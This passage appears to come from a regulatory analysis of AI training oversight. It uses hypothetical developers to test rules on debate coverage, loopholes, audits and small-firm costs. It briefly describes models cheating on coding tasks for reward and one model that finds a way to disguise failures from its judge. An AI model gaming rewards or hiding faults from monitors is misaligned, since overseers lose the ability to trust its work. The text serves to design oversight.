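Oxmere's application is partial. It debated 54,000 of its 120,000 cybersecurity episodes, which were each about twice as long as its other episodes. Its overall coverage is 94% by episodes and 90% by tokens, so it meets the general minimum and fails only in cybersecurity, where it needs another 42,000 debates.

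Oxmere chooses a cheaper option for its next run. It lets the model attempt the other 66,000 tasks outside reinforcement learning, has an ordinary AI judge pick the best attempts, and fine-tunes the model on those. Oxmere argues that these attempts aren't episodes because this is supervised training with no reward. Its declared coverage rises to 100% in cybersecurity and 98% overall, but the model still learns from any attempts that fooled the ordinary judge.

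Section 8 is a catch-all meant to cover moves like this. Developers will object that it is unpredictable, and they have a point, because nobody can list in advance everything that might defeat a purpose. The clause reduces the harm to developers by letting them ask the regulator first, as Oxmere could have done, and by sparing them a fine for an honest mistake, though they must still repair the training. The regulator should then add attempts selected for fine-tuning to the definition of an episode, so that the next developer can find this case in the rule. A developer with an unusual but sincere method will still face some uncertainty, but without a catch-all, Oxmere could keep using its trick until somebody rewrote the definition.

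#### Fellbrook's September update

Fellbrook debated all 800,000 of its episodes, including 300,000 coding episodes, before releasing its model in July, and its judge was good. In September it trained the model on another 60,000 coding episodes without debate, rewarding it whenever customers accepted the code. Fellbrook had therefore debated 300,000 of 360,000 coding episodes, or 83%, so it would pass a rule that pooled the whole year.

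Section 4 treats September as a new stage because Fellbrook had changed what supplied the reward, and coverage in that stage was zero. Fellbrook can keep rewarding code that customers accept, but it has to add debates to at least 54,000 of the episodes. Customers may accept code that looks right but fails later, and a critic might catch the flaw.

Fellbrook also objects that its September reward is a trade secret. Developers have secrets worth protecting, but an inspector can see the reward formula without the public seeing it. Section 7 only requires Fellbrook to publish percentages, which don't reveal how many episodes it ran.

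The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* suggests a low-effort way to check records like these. A regulator picks one real case and asks the company to reconstruct it within a set time, such as 72 hours, with sensitive details redacted or open only to the reviewer. For a September episode, the inspector would ask for the task, the answer, the critic's attack, the verdict, the reward, the model version and the name of whoever approved the settings. Fellbrook would have no critic's attack to produce. *Proof Drills* treats an incomplete file as a sign of a weak control, not proof of wrongdoing, which is sensible for a single case.

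#### Quenby's savings

Quenby is a small developer that saves money where it can. It didn't debate its 200,000 maths problems, because a program the model can't access checks the answers, and it declared this before training. It debated 276,000 of the remaining 300,000 episodes, or 92%. It debated 82% of episodes in coding and 85% in computer use, choosing which to leave out at random. The model did no work in the other two domains. Quenby's coverage was nearly the same when measured in tokens.

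Quenby also uses a small judge and skips the rebuttal, but it still complies. The judge catches 83% of serious faults and penalises 9% of sound work, so it meets both limits. The model gets its task reward only if the judge approves. In coding, cheating would raise the model's chance of passing from 45% to 95%, but averaged across debated and undebated episodes, a cheat earns 0.30 and an honest attempt earns 0.42.

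Sixty percent of the way through the run, the judge's catch rate in coding drops to 76% because the model has found a new way to disguise failures. Quenby reports the drop four days later. It gives the judge more time per verdict, which brings the catch rate back to 83%. It also repeats the training done since the previous test, and it pays no fine.

The clause still burdens Quenby more, relative to its size, than it would a large firm, because the inspector's sample hardly grows with the size of the run. At 860 episodes per domain, Quenby's two domains require 1,720 checks, or one for every 291 episodes. A firm with 50 million episodes in the same two domains would also need 1,720 checks, or one for every 29,070 episodes.

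A regulator could reduce this burden by building the secret test cases itself and charging developers in proportion to their revenue. It could instead exempt small firms, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold. Charging by revenue is the better choice if small firms can train dangerous models, because an exemption would leave those models uninspected under the clause.
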